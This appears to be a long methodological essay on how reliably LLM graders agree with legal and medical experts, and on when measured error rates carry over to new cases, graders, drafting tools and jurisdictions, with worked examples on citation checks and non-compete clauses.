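Some of the gain on correctness may come from defining it more clearly. A lawyer using the five-step scale could call an accurate but incomplete answer "mostly correct". With LeMAJ's tags, an omission lowers only the relevance score. The clearer definition would still be a benefit, because lawyers who use a word in the same way produce more reliable labels.

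Another example suggests why relevance did not improve. A contract never defined its "effective date", and the answer said so, gave two possible dates and recommended that a lawyer review the discrepancy. LeMAJ tagged all four points as correct and relevant, for a relevance score of 1. A human expert considered only one of the dates relevant, which gave a score of 0.4. The two agreed on every fact in the answer but differed on what someone asking for the effective date would want to know, which splitting the answer more carefully could not settle.

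### Rating quality and risk

*ACORD* is the best source on how lawyers disagree about the quality of a clause. Lawyers rarely draft from scratch, so Wang and colleagues collected clauses that could serve as models for 114 requests, such as "cap on liability equals 12 months payment". Two experienced attorneys and one trained student independently rated each clause from 1 to 5, using a four-page rubric. A rating of 3 or more means the clause is relevant. If the three ratings differed by more than two points, or the raters disagreed on relevance, a panel of three to six attorneys reviewed the clause and adjusted the scores until they were within two points of each other. The final rating is the average of the three scores.

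The panel dealt with disagreement in 21% of the ratings, but the annotators did not necessarily agree on the other 79%. A clause rated 3 by one annotator and 5 by another did not go to the panel, even though a 3 means that the clause has defects, such as being unclear or too one-sided, and a 5 means that it is exemplary. The total of 126,000 rated pairs of request and clause also overstates the expert effort. People rated only about 3,500 of them, and the other 123,000 or so automatically received the lowest rating because the clause came from a different category.

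The search systems that Wang and colleagues tested were much better at finding relevant clauses than at finding the best ones. One of the strongest, which used GPT-4o to rank clauses, scored 81% for putting clauses rated at least 3 in its top five results, 60% for those rated at least 4, and 17% for those rated 5. The labels may explain some of this decline. A clause counts as a 5 only if at least two of the three annotators gave it a 5 and the other gave it at least a 4, so one strict annotator could keep a clause out of the top group.

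An older study, *Better Call GPT, Comparing Large Language Models Against Lawyers* (Martin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2024), tested whether language models could identify legal issues in contracts as well as junior lawyers and outsourced reviewers. The best models of the time did at least as well. According to *Better Call GPT*, a summary from Onit, the legal software company behind the study, the material was ten procurement contracts from the US and New Zealand, and senior lawyers' answers were the benchmark. A junior lawyer who was right where the senior lawyers were wrong would have lost marks. The result therefore supports the claim that models can imitate senior lawyers' verdicts, which is useful to a firm that trusts those lawyers, but it doesn't show that the verdicts are right.

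Studies of clause risk rely on even less human evidence. In *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency*, Narayanan and Singh (2026) had four small models draft nearly 9,000 clauses. Three LLM graders scored each clause for severity from 1 to 5 on nine qualities, then ranked one another's assessments anonymously, and the top-ranked assessment was used as the result. The clause's overall risk was the highest of its nine scores, so that good grammar could not offset an illegal term. The graders put 36% of the clauses at level 3 and 23% at level 4.

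People reviewed about 10% of the clauses, but Narayanan and Singh report no figure for agreement between those reviewers and the graders, leaving that to future work. The omission matters more than usual because taking the highest of the nine scores also makes false alarms more likely. If the graders wrongly gave a sound clause a 4 or more on each quality 3% of the time, and those errors were independent, the chance of at least one error across the nine qualities would be 1 − 0.97⁹, or 24%. That is about the share of clauses that the study puts at levels 4 and 5. Errors on different qualities probably tend to occur together, which would lower the 24%, but without the graders' specificity nobody can tell how many of the clauses rated risky really were. A random sample of human reviews would also be needed, because the study deliberately reviewed more of the severe cases.

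### Agreement in medicine and on appeals

Medicine has enough studies to compare agreement across many tasks. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies that used LLM graders. It compared rates of agreement with experts for 13 of them, which ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%.

| Task | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|
| Scoring multiple-choice questions based on clinical guidelines | 96% |
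| Checking statements in hospital summaries | 89% |
| Rating mental health counselling | 73% |
| Matching biomedical terms, with four possible labels | 66% |

A legal study found differences of similar size within one task. *AppellateGen* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a DeepSeek model to grade AI-written judgments in Chinese appeals, and four legal experts reviewed 50 cases. Kappa between the grader and the experts was 0.45 on the predicted outcome (affirm or reverse). Rank correlations were 0.77 for whether the ruling matched the real one, 0.71 for reasoning, 0.63 for the use of statutes and 0.45 for the facts. These figures are rough; if the 50 cases were evenly split between outcomes, the 95% interval for kappa would run from about 0.2 to 0.7.

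Four factors might explain why agreement differs between tasks: whether there is a source text, the number of grades, how far experts agree with each other, and how subtle the errors are. Studies of different tasks rarely vary only one of these, so comparisons between them are weak evidence. The best evidence, from studies that changed one factor and kept the rest the same, suggests that expert consensus matters most for differences between tasks, and that subtle errors can make the same grader much worse at the same task.

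### A source text to compare against

Checking hospital summaries against patient records produced more agreement than rating counselling, for which no document contains the right answer. This fits the idea that a source text makes grading easier, but agreement also differed between questions graded against the same text. LeMAJ's reviewers had the same contract for both scores and agreed far more often on correctness than on relevance. The PricewaterhouseCoopers graders had the cited page for both of their questions, and their lowest kappas were 0.32 on relevance and 0.58 on support.

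Comparing two texts can require difficult judgement. In *JUDGEBERT* (2025), annotators compared legal sentences with simplified versions. They agreed well on what kind of text each sentence was, but only weakly on whether the simplified version kept the legal meaning. Yang and colleagues' grader had its lowest correlation with experts on the facts, where a source text should help most. A likely reason is that, under their rubric, graders treat an omission differently if the detail is "non-critical". The case file contains the details but does not show which are critical.

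A source text therefore helps when it contains the answer. It can show whether the Todos clause has a cap, but not whether the cap is acceptable to a particular client.

### The number of grades

Exact agreement is harder on a scale with more grades. Two people choosing at random agree half the time with two equally likely grades, and a fifth of the time with five. This explains some differences in raw agreement, but not many others. LeMAJ's reviewers used five steps for both scores and agreed on 77% of answers for correctness and 53% for relevance. Piccioli and colleagues' tax experts scored every quality from 1 to 5 and gave identical scores for 64% to 100% of the issues, depending on which quality they were scoring.

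Fewer grades don't guarantee a higher kappa either. Yang and colleagues' grader had a kappa of 0.45 on an outcome with only two possible values, while a medical grader in Li and colleagues' review had a kappa of 0.67 on a four-level scale of clinical risk. *LAMUS* (2026), a collection of sentences from US court opinions labeled by their role in the legal argument, reports a kappa of 0.85 between people and a language model. The paper calls this step "human verification", so the people may have seen the model's labels first, which would raise the kappa.

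In the human rights cases, Raina and colleagues' law students almost always agreed on whether a legal step was present, and their scores for thoroughness were within one point of each other 87% of the time, but agreement beyond chance was very low on both. Switching from five grades to two made the students look more consistent without making them much better at identifying the same faults. In *RECITE*, kappa was lower for an accept-or-reject verdict than for a five-point scale. Experts who differ by half a grade on a borderline item give opposite verdicts if the cut-off lies between their grades.

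### Consensus among experts

A grader can hardly agree reliably with experts who disagree with each other. Li and colleagues describe a grader that agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items but with the majority of experts on only 51%. Matching any one expert is easier by design, but the grader's verdicts were the same in both comparisons, so the two figures would have been identical if the experts had always agreed. The whole 32-point gap therefore comes from disagreement among the experts.

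In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, experts agreed closely with one another, and the LLM graders also agreed closely with them. Kappa between pairs of experts ranged from 0.62 to 0.91 across three kinds of score, and the graders' kappas with the experts' pooled labels were 0.77, 0.82 and 0.84. Agreement among people makes such results possible but does not guarantee them. On one of Omar and colleagues' datasets, alpha among people was 0.90, yet no grader passed their test.

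*Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025) lists three sources of expert disagreement from earlier research: the annotators, the guidelines and the concepts themselves. LeMAJ's experiment helps to separate them because it changed the guidelines, giving lawyers ready-made points and fixed tags. This change led lawyers to agree on 17 more answers for correctness but only one more for relevance, so most of the disagreement about relevance probably comes from the concept or from differences between lawyers. A developer could narrow the concept by stating who is asking and why, as a firm does when it specifies which side of a contract it represents.

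Some apparent disagreement is only about notation. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), a study of whether graders notice that a document is out of date, had two annotators label the same 20 cases. Kappa was 0.60 for their decisions, but they named the same deciding clauses in only 15% of cases. On a separate field for new clause numbers, kappa was 0.06, mostly because one annotator wrote "4.2" where the official register had "4(2)". Differences in notation may also have lowered the 15% figure, as may the requirement that the whole list of clauses match. Still, two lawyers who reach the same verdict for different reasons are likely to disagree on the next contract, because only one of those reasons may apply to it.

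### Subtle errors

Li and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 with human annotators when it judged whether medical concepts were valid. When researchers subtly altered the concepts, kappa fell to 0.24, even though the grader and the type of task stayed the same.

The grader may have missed the alterations, but kappa alone cannot establish this. The working grader's kappa fell just as far between the validation set and use, with no change in its error rates. If nearly all of the altered concepts were invalid, the change in base rate could explain some of the fall. The sharp drop in Goo and colleagues' catch rate on harder faults is stronger evidence, because a catch rate does not depend on the base rate.

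In *ACORD*, Wang and colleagues had a language model write a liability cap, and an attorney marked up the result. The cap limited the seller's liability to the price the buyer had paid, and the next section listed exceptions for fraud and other misconduct, so the draft had every element that Ironclad's sample rule requires. But the cap began "Notwithstanding any provision to the contrary in this Agreement", so on a literal reading it overrode the exceptions. And because it counted only money already paid, a seller whose buyer had not yet paid would owe almost nothing, however serious the seller's breach. The attorney replaced the opening words and changed "paid" to "paid and payable". A grader that only checked for the rule's elements would pass both versions, and a validation set in which every faulty clause lacked a cap would not expose that mistake.

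## When a measured agreement holds for new cases

A grader can lose agreement with experts when the cases it checks change, even if its model and prompt stay the same. *PromptOps* (2026) calls this "judge drift". Faults can become more or less common, the cases can become harder to judge, or the rule for what counts as a fault can change. Each change affects different statistics.

### When faults become more common

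Suppose a firm's lawyers start drafting with a chatbot, and the share of faulty citations rises from 2% to 10%. If the new faults are as easy to catch as the old ones, the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay at 90%. Its predictive values and kappa change, but the firm can calculate them from the old error rates if it knows the new base rate.

The Rogan-Gladen correction relies on the same assumption, so it stays unbiased when the labelled items have a different base rate from the new ones, as Lee and colleagues showed. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) confirmed this on preferences between pairs of chatbot answers. One side won about 51% of the new pairs, and the researchers varied its share of wins in the labelled set. Rogan-Gladen's average error stayed below one percentage point. Their own method, which converts each score directly into an expected label,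 was off by 14 points when the labelled set had 30% or 70% wins.

The opposite happens when someone selects items by the grader's verdict: predictive values carry over, but error rates do not. In the earlier example, the firm's lawyers read all 116 flagged citations but only 300 of the 884 passed ones, and found no faults among those 300. In that sample, 16% of flags are right, as in the whole batch, but specificity seems to be 300 / 398, or 75%. Weighting each passed citation by 884 / 300 brings specificity back to 90%.

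### When cases become harder

Sensitivity is an average over different kinds of fault. Suppose the grader catches 98% of obvious faults, such as a cited page about something else, and 58% of subtle ones, such as a page on the right topic that does not state the rule. If four in five faults in the validation set are obvious, sensitivity is:

0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 58% = 90%

If only one in five is obvious in the new batch, it is:

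0.2 × 98% + 0.8 × 58% = 66%

Specificity can change in the same way. Suppose the grader passes 95% of sound citations when the page uses the brief's wording, and 70% when the page makes the point in other words. If the share of sound citations with matching wording also falls from four in five to one in five, specificity drops from 90% to 75%.

In a batch of 1,000 citations with 20 faults, the grader now catches about 13 faults and raises 245 false alarms. The base rate is still 2%, but the Rogan-Gladen correction with the old error rates would give 20%, because it counts most of the extra false alarms as real faults. Only the rates for each kind of case (98%, 58%, 95% and 70%) still apply. If a developer publishes these rates separately, a firm can recalculate the averages for its own mix of cases, but it needs some labelled cases to know that mix.

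In medicine this is called the spectrum effect. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) states that a test developed where a disease is common typically has lower sensitivity and higher specificity where the disease is rarer. The base rate and the mix of cases therefore often change together. *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test*, a study of *Helicobacter pylori* infection, notes that sensitivity depends on how severe the disease is, and specificity depends on what other conditions people without the disease have.

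Subtle faults in legal briefs, like mild disease, are harder to detect. The difference can be large for citations. Goo and colleagues' threshold caught 90% of one kind of unsupported claim but 37% of a harder kind. A grader's results on obvious planted errors are therefore a poor guide to how it will do on a careful firm's briefs, because the lawyers have probably already removed most such errors. Specificity may not follow the medical pattern, since careful lawyers may also cite pages whose support is harder to recognise.

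### When the rule changes

Suppose 40 of the 980 sound citations in the original batch point to a page like 318 of *Mullane*, where the court repeats a rule it has already stated, and the grader passes 36 of them. A new client accepts only the page where the court first states the rule, so these 40 citations become faults. The documents and the grader's verdicts are the same, but the batch now contains 60 faults, and the grader flagged only 22 of them. Sensitivity falls from 90% to 37%, while the agreement rate falls only to 87%.

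| | Original batch | More faults | Harder cases | Stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faults per 1,000 | 20 | 100 | 20 | 60 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 90% | 66% | 37% |
| Specificity | 90% | 90% | 75% | 90% |
| Flags that are right | 16% | 50% | 5% | 19% |
| Passes that are right | 99.8% | 98.8% | 99.1% | 95.7% |
| Agreement rate | 90% | 90% | 75% | 87% |
| Kappa | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.06 | 0.19 |

Specificity stays the same under the stricter rule here only because the grader happened to pass 90% of the disputed citations, the same share as of the other sound ones. In general, changing the rule can alter any of the figures. The developer can recalculate them by relabeling the old validation set under the new rule, which takes expert time but no new citations.

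### Confidence scores in a new domain

*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* tested whether corrections to a grader's confidence scores carry over to new material. In eight domains, including arithmetic, computer code, reading comprehension and summaries, thirteen graders estimated the probability that each answer was correct. For each grader and every ordered pair of domains, the researchers fitted a correction in the first domain and applied it in the second. They repeated this for eight of the graders with a second set of answers, for a total of 1,176 transfers.

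The paper proves that the accuracy gap, meaning the difference between the shares of correct answers in two domains, can be the same whether a grader's probabilities remain right in the new domain or become badly misleading. Suppose a grader gives half the citations a 25% chance of being sound and the other half a 75% chance, and both figures are right in the old domain. In a new domain, they may still be right, or they may be reversed, so that the citations given 25% are sound 75% of the time and the others 25% of the time. Half of all citations are sound in every case, so the accuracy gap is always zero and a developer can't use it to predict which outcome will occur.

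The paper also proves a limit on methods that use only unlabelled cases from the new domain. If all the new citations look the same to the grader, and either 25% or 75% of them are sound, a method without labels has the same information in both situations and must give the same probability. That probability will be wrong by at least 25 percentage points in one of them. The stricter client is a practical example, since the same documents and verdicts contained 20 faults under one rule and 60 under another.

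Unlabelled cases can still help if the rule has not changed and the old data include cases like the new ones, because the developer can then give those old cases more weight. When the researchers tried this on their eight domains, it made no difference on average. A simple program could usually tell the old questions from the new ones perfectly, so there were hardly any old cases like the new ones.

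A few labels from the new domain were more useful. In the main group of 448 transfers, the researchers fitted temperature scaling to 16 new labels, and the result was worse than the grader's raw probabilities in only 9% of transfers. This share is the harm rate. For Platt scaling fitted on the old domain, it was 34%. These two figures differ in the correction method as well as in the source of the labels, so the full comparison is more informative:

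| Harm rate | Fitted on the old domain | Fitted on 16 labels from the new domain |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 13% | 9% |
| Platt scaling | 34% | 12% |

New labels made a large difference to Platt scaling but only a small one to temperature scaling, where the confidence intervals overlap almost completely. A likely reason is that Platt scaling also fits the old domain's base rate, which may be wrong for the new domain. Temperature scaling is therefore the better choice for a firm with no new labels, preferably fitted on several old domains together. That version improved the probabilities almost as much on average as the 16 new labels did, though its harm rate was 17%.

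The accuracy gap was a weak predictor of the change in error after Platt scaling. The correlation was 0.25 for one set of answers and 0.09 for the other, and both confidence intervals included zero. The grader's raw error on the 16 labelled cases was a better predictor. The paper also offers a formal test that can prove a transfer has failed, but in simulations it detected only 13% of failures, even with 1,024 labels.

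Twelve of the 13 graders were open models with at most about 9 billion parameters, and the other was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of the labels came from fixed rules, such as matching an answer key or running a program's tests, and no human experts took part. Each domain had only 40 items, so each transfer result is based on 24 test items. Sixteen labels would also be too few for citation checks, because at a 2% base rate a random sample of 16 usually contains no faults.

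Scores can carry over well when experts in different fields look for the same things. Hallmen and André (2026), in *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora*, studied three collections of practice conversations about tick bites, vaccination and schoolchildren. Small LLM graders scored techniques such as paraphrasing, and a statistical model used those scores to predict an expert's overall rating. The model's rank correlation with the experts averaged 0.53 when it was trained on two collections and tested on the third, and 0.42 when it was trained and tested on the same collection. Training on the other collections still gave better results when both versions had equal amounts of training data.

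All three collections came from one university, and their rating forms covered similar techniques, so the grading rule changed little between them. Rank correlation also doesn't measure differences in strictness. The study is therefore good evidence that an ordering can hold for new cases, but it doesn't show that a pass mark can.

### When a different model writes the text

A firm that validates a grader on one drafting tool's output may later buy another tool. Fiedler shows that a grader's error rates can change even when both tools answer the same questions. Mistral Large graded Gemma 3 12B's and Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to biology questions. It wrongly flagged 1% of Qwen's correct answers but 25% of Gemma's.

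Gemma answered 77% of the questions correctly and Qwen 72%, but the uncorrected verdicts put Gemma 13 percentage points behind. When Fiedler applied the Rogan-Gladen correction to both models using error rates measured on Qwen, Gemma's estimated deficit grew to 33 points, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points.

Fiedler's formula for this kind of error, rewritten for a fault rate, is:

error in the estimate = [b × change in sensitivity + (1 − b) × change in false-alarm rate] / J

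Here b is the true base rate and J is Youden's J on the old validation set. When faults are rare, a change in the false-alarm rate matters far more than an equal change in sensitivity. If a new drafting tool raised the working grader's false-alarm rate from 10% to 15%, the firm would estimate that 8% of citations were faulty instead of 2%.

Fiedler recommends comparing J for the two models before reusing error rates, and treats a small difference as necessary but not sufficient for reusing them. In his results for mathematics questions, the two values of J did not clearly differ, yet reusing Qwen's error rates made Gemma appear 9 points worse than Qwen when the two were practically equal. On engineering questions, Mistral Large caught 80% of Qwen's wrong answers but only 64% of Gemma's. Despite this clear difference, the interval for the difference in J included zero, partly because the grader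 did slightly better on Gemma's correct answers. It is therefore safer to compare sensitivity and specificity separately.

Landesberg and Narayan offer a test for graders that return scores. They use labelled answers from one system to learn what label to expect for each score. For a new system, they recommend collecting about 50 to 200 more labels and averaging the differences between the actual and expected labels. If the average clearly differs from zero, the developer should refit the mapping from scores to labels or refuse to report a figure.

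In the main experiment, five chatbot configurations answered the same 4,961 prompts. The mapping learned on one of them passed the test for a repeat run, a larger model and a changed prompt. It failed for a deliberately unhelpful version, whose quality it overestimated by 0.31 on a 0-to-1 scale. Since the prompts were identical, the failure came entirely from differences in the answers. But GPT-5 supplied the reference labels, so the experiment does not show whether the mapping would match human experts.

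The test also checks only the average, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose the working grader again flags 116 citations in a new batch, but only 8 of the 20 faults are among them. The batch would pass because it has the expected 20 faults, even though the grader missed 12 of them instead of 2. Landesberg and Narayan suggest also checking separate bands of scores. For a pass-or-flag grader, that means checking the flagged and passed items separately.

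### When the grader changes

A new model version or a reworded prompt makes a different grader, even if the product's name stays the same. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three models score the same machine-learning research proposals, and each upgrade had a different effect:

- **Qwen 3.5 to 3.6:** scores became more lenient by about 0.3 standard deviations.
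- **Gemma 3 to 4:** scores became stricter on a specially constructed test set, but not clearly so on ordinary proposals.
- **Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2:** 93% of the proposals received the same score.

The new Mistral version still wrote a different, specific explanation for each proposal, so someone who read only the explanations would not have noticed a problem. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning partly restored the spread of the new version's scores but had no effect on the old version. A prompt that works with one version may therefore not work with the next.

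Zhang and Yang recommend a different remedy for each problem. If all the scores have moved by a similar amount, the developer can adjust them. If the order of the items has changed, adjusting the scores cannot fix it, so the new version has to score the old items again. If nearly everything gets the same score, the developer should not use the new version for that task. To find out which problem applies, they suggest making about 200 test calls on items of known quality before the switch.

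Upgrading the grader may not improve its verdicts either. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports 18 comparisons, each between neighbouring versions or sizes of a model on one dataset. Only two showed a clear gain, both from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size up.

Firms may not know that a grader has changed, because the models behind hosted services can change without a new version number (*Reliability without Validity*, 2026). *Who Drifted* (2026) covers how to tell a change in the grader from a change in the system being graded. One of its test changes was a stricter prompt, which told the grader to choose the lower score when undecided between two. A simple safeguard is to run the grader regularly on a fixed set of old items. If its verdicts differ from earlier ones by more than the usual variation between runs, the grader has changed.

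### How to revalidate

A developer who wants to use an old figure in a new setting can check it as follows:

1. Run the grader again on the old validation set, to see whether its verdicts have changed.
2. Ask the experts whether the old labels still follow the right rule, and relabel the set if they do not.
3. Draw random samples of flagged and passed items from the new setting, and have experts label them without seeing the verdicts.
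4. Estimate the new error rates with intervals, counting each labelled item as many times as needed to represent its group.
5. Compare them with the old rates against a limit chosen in advance, and accept, refit or withdraw the figure.

Suppose the firm does this for the batch of harder cases, where the grader flags 258 citations instead of 116. The higher flag rate is a warning, but it does not show whether there are more faults or more false alarms. If the old error rates still applied, about 20% of the citations would be faulty and 69% of the flags would be right. The lawyers read 100 of the flagged citations and find only five faults, so the old error rates no longer apply. They also read 300 of the 742 passed citations and find three faults.

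Scaled up to the whole batch, these results suggest about 13 faults among the flagged citations and 7 among the passed ones. Specificity is about 75%, give or take roughly two points. Sensitivity is about 64%, but that figure is very uncertain because it depends on only three missed faults.

A new test justifies keeping an old figure only if the new interval excludes any decline large enough to matter. Finding no significant difference is not enough, because a small sample can miss a large change. If the firm had tested only 20 sound citations and the grader had passed 15, the 95% interval for specificity would run from 51% to 91%, which includes the old 90% even though the grader's real specificity is now 75%.

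**Refitting** is appropriate when the grader still separates faulty items from sound ones but its error rates have changed. The firm can replace the old specificity with 75%, or choose a new cut-off if the grader gives scores. It should then check the result on labels it did not use for the refit.

A team should **withdraw** a figure when the new sample cannot support a replacement, when the interval for J includes zero, or when the experts cannot agree on the new rule. In this example, the firm should withdraw its 90% sensitivity figure. The lawyers could replace it by planting subtle errors in the new documents and measuring how many the grader catches. Until then, the firm can still use the grader's flags, but it should not tell clients what share of faults the grader catches.

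## Differences between jurisdictions

Suppose an employee promises not to work for a competitor within 20 miles of the employer's office for six months after leaving. A Florida court would probably enforce that promise if the employer had customer relationships to protect, but in California it is void. A grader that passes the clause is therefore right in Florida and wrong in California. A change of jurisdiction can reverse the correct label for almost every clause of one type, while the stricter client in the earlier example changed it for 40 citations out of 1,000.

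### One non-compete clause in two states

Most US states enforce non-competes that are reasonable in length and area, according to *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025), the law firm Seyfarth Shaw's handbook on California employment law. California's statute, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 16600*, instead voids any contract that restrains someone from a lawful profession, trade or business, with a few exceptions. An amendment that took effect in 2024 requires courts to read this rule broadly, so an employer can't save a non-compete by drafting it narrowly.

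Florida's general statute on the subject, *Valid restraints of trade or commerce* (Florida Senate, 2024), takes the opposite approach. The employer needs a signed document and must prove a legitimate business interest, such as relationships with specific customers. It must also show that the restraint is reasonably necessary to protect that interest. For an ordinary former employee, courts presume that six months or less is reasonable and that more than two years is unreasonable, though either side can rebut these presumptions with evidence. If a restraint is too long or too broad, the court must narrow it.

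| Length of the restraint | California | Florida |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Void | Courts presume the length is reasonable |
| 18 months | Void | No presumption either way |
| 3 years | Void | Courts presume it is too long, and must shorten it if so |

The three-year clause shows why a rubric written for one jurisdiction may not work in another either. A Florida lawyer should probably flag the clause if the rubric's question is whether a court would enforce it as written, but could pass it if the question is whether it binds the employee at all, because a court would enforce a shorter version. In California both questions have the same answer, so a rubric written there would not need to distinguish them.

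The contract may not settle which state's law applies. Under a related California provision, in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 16600.5*, a void non-compete is unenforceable wherever and whenever the employee signed it. If an employee signs in Miami and moves to Los Angeles, a California court may therefore find them free to compete, while a Florida court might disagree. A reference label for such a clause is incomplete unless it specifies the jurisdiction.

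### A grader that keeps its old habits

A hypothetical validation set contains 200 non-competes, where a fault is a clause a court would not enforce as written. Under Florida law, 40 are faulty. A grader with 90% sensitivity and specificity flags 36 of those and 16 of the 160 sound ones, for a total of 52. Under California law, all 200 are faulty, assuming no exception applies, but a grader that still applies Florida's standard flags the same 52.

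A grader developed in California and then used in another state might have learned to flag every non-compete, which is the right policy in California but may not be in the other state.

| Grader developed for | Law that applies | Faulty clauses | Faults flagged | False alarms | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | Florida | 40 | 36 | 16 | 90% |
| Florida | California | 200 | 52 | 0 | 26% |
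| California | California | 200 | 200 | 0 | 100% |
| California | Florida | 40 | 40 | 160 | 20% |

The California grader's perfect score is the least informative figure in the table. A program that searched for the word "compete" might score just as well, and ordinary California non-competes can't be used to test whether a grader can tell a reasonable restraint from an unreasonable one.

A developer who looks only at overall agreement could miss the problem. If the 200 non-competes were part of a batch of 10,000 clauses, and the Florida grader stayed 90% accurate on the rest, its overall agreement in California would fall only from 90% to 88.7%, even though it would miss 148 of the 200 void non-competes.

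### Telling the grader which law applies

A developer can name the jurisdiction in the prompt and supply the relevant statute, but whether this is enough depends on how well the model distinguishes between legal systems. *CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with multiple-choice questions that apply Chinese, Californian and German law to the same facts. In one example, a 16-year-old buys a paid online membership. In China the contract may depend on a guardian's ratification, in California the minor may be able to cancel it, and in Germany it may need a legal representative's consent, before or after the purchase.

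When a question named one jurisdiction, four leading commercial models chose the right answer 98% to 100% of the time. These scores probably overstate the models' accuracy, because a question entered the benchmark only if three other language models had agreed on its answer. When the models had to match each of three jurisdictions to its own conclusion, Claude Opus 4.8 got all three right on 87% of questions, while GPT-5.6 did so on only 44%.

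I doubt that GPT-5.6's low score is mainly due to confusion between legal systems. A model that swapped two countries' rules would get two of the three answers wrong. The published figures imply that GPT-5.6 got an average of 2.8 out of three wrong on the questions it failed, which could mean that it misread the task or answered in the wrong format. Claude averaged 1.3 wrong on its failed questions, so its errors look more like legal mistakes. Claude's errors are a good reason to check each jurisdiction separately instead of asking about several in one prompt.

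Smaller models had trouble even with one jurisdiction at a time. Qwen3-8B correctly answered 95% of the questions on Chinese law, 90% on Californian law and 57% on German law. A firm that tested such a model only on Chinese questions would have no warning that it did much worse on German law. However, Yang and colleagues tested how well models answer legal questions, and a model could be better or worse at grading someone else's answers.

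*ContractNerd* (2025) describes a tool that judges existing text. Its developers at New York University ran it on the same lease clauses under New Jersey and California law. The tool rated an arbitration clause medium risk in New Jersey and a clause limiting the landlord's duty to provide services high risk there, but it rated both low risk in California. The developers conclude that the tool "performs appropriately different analyses", but they report no expert labels for either state.

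Different verdicts show that the state's name affects the tool's output, but not that either verdict is right. The clause on the landlord's duties reads more like a sentence from a court opinion than a term in a lease, so lawyers might not agree on a label for it. A professor of contract law reviewed the tool's work on New York leases. He doubted one of its firmest verdicts, that the law prohibits a tenant from waiving a certain kind of lawsuit, because such a waiver may be enforceable if the tenant agrees to it.

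### Sources the grader cannot open

Agreement can also fall in a new country because the grader doesn't have access to the text of the law there. In that case, the correct labels are the same as before, and giving the grader the missing text could restore the earlier agreement rate.

The obstacle to checking citations differs by country. Free databases in the US often lack official page numbers. Canada has a free database, CanLII, that covers every Canadian jurisdiction and contains most court opinions. As Liu and colleagues point out, Canadian courts can reasonably expect even people without a lawyer to use it to check that a case exists. But CanLII did not allow automated agents when Liu and colleagues wrote, so an open-source citation checker couldn't use it. A Canadian citation may therefore be easier for a person to check than an American one, but harder for a grader.

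The effect on the error rates depends on how the grader handles opinions it cannot open. Suppose the working grader cannot open 30% of the cited opinions, with faulty and sound citations equally affected. If it flags every citation it cannot check, its sensitivity rises from 90% to 93% and its specificity falls from 90% to 63%. If it passes them all, sensitivity falls to 63% and specificity rises to 93%. A separate "could not check" result avoids both distortions and shows the lawyer which citations to look up by hand.

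### Citation forms and the weight of precedent

A Chinese legal report mostly cites statutes by name and article number instead of cases by volume and page. A program built for one format may not recognise the other, but a developer can fix that without asking experts to relabel anything.

The weight of precedent is a harder problem because it can change the label a reviewer gives a citation. A California brief might cite a Florida decision for a point of contract law. The case exists and the cited page supports the claim, but a California judge does not have to follow it. A reviewer asked only whether the page supports the claim would pass the citation, while one asked whether the case is good authority might flag it.

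Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *LegalCiteTrust*, developed a set of labels for AI-written research reports on Chinese law. Each citation gets three scores from 0 to 1:

- **Existence:** whether the cited statute and article, or the cited case, can be found. A statute that has expired gets half marks.
- **Fidelity:** whether the report describes the source accurately. Leaving out a key condition costs half the marks.
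- **Applicability:** whether the source supports the claim it is cited for. A source that supports only a narrower claim gets half marks.

The citation's overall score is the product of its three scores. A real statute that is described without a key condition and cited for more than it supports would get 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

A legal expert labelled a sample of 837 judgements to validate the automated labels, using the citation, the claim and the source text. The expert and the system chose the same label about 90% of the time, and the average kappa across six categories was 0.82. The system uses database lookups instead of a language model to decide whether a statute exists, but these did not inflate the average kappa, which was 0.84 for fidelity and applicability alone.

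The choice of expert is a bigger concern, because the same person had led most of the work on refining the labelling rules. That work used a separate pilot set, and the researchers fixed the rules before the final evaluation. A second, less involved expert independently labelled the statute citations.

| Kappa on statute citations | Grader and first expert | Second expert and first expert |
|---|---|---|
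| Fidelity | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Applicability | 0.80 | 0.83 |

On fidelity, the grader matched the first expert more closely than a second expert did, probably because the grader's instructions contain the first expert's view of what counts as a key omission. Li and colleagues describe the result as agreement with their labelling protocol, not as proof of legal truth. The two experts still agreed well enough to suggest that other Chinese lawyers could apply the protocol in much the same way.

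The Chinese audit's kappa of 0.82 and GPT-5's 41% precision on American briefs are different measures, so comparing them does not show that Chinese citations are easier to check. The test data also differed, since the American test used mostly planted errors, while the Chinese audit used citations that AI systems had produced.

Even a kappa from American briefs would not be comparable, because the experts would be answering different questions. Of the 837 judgements, 598 concerned statutes, but the American test was about cases. Li and colleagues note that in a common-law country, applicability might also depend on whether a precedent is binding, how similar its facts are and how later courts have treated it. Cases were harder than statutes even at the simplest step, where the system and the expert disagreed on whether a case existed 14 times out of 107, compared with 3 out of 257 for statutes.

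### Language

A grader may also do worse in another country simply because the documents are in another language. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used graders in multilingual settings or in languages with little training data. Of these, 23 compared the grader with human or other reference labels in at least one language, eight had no direct check, and two tested only whether the grader was consistent.

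Even the 23 often left some languages unchecked. One team built a grader for dialogues in English, French, German, Italian and Chinese, but compared it with human ratings only in English, where a check was least necessary. A vendor that advertises "validated" contract review in five languages could be relying on the same kind of evidence.

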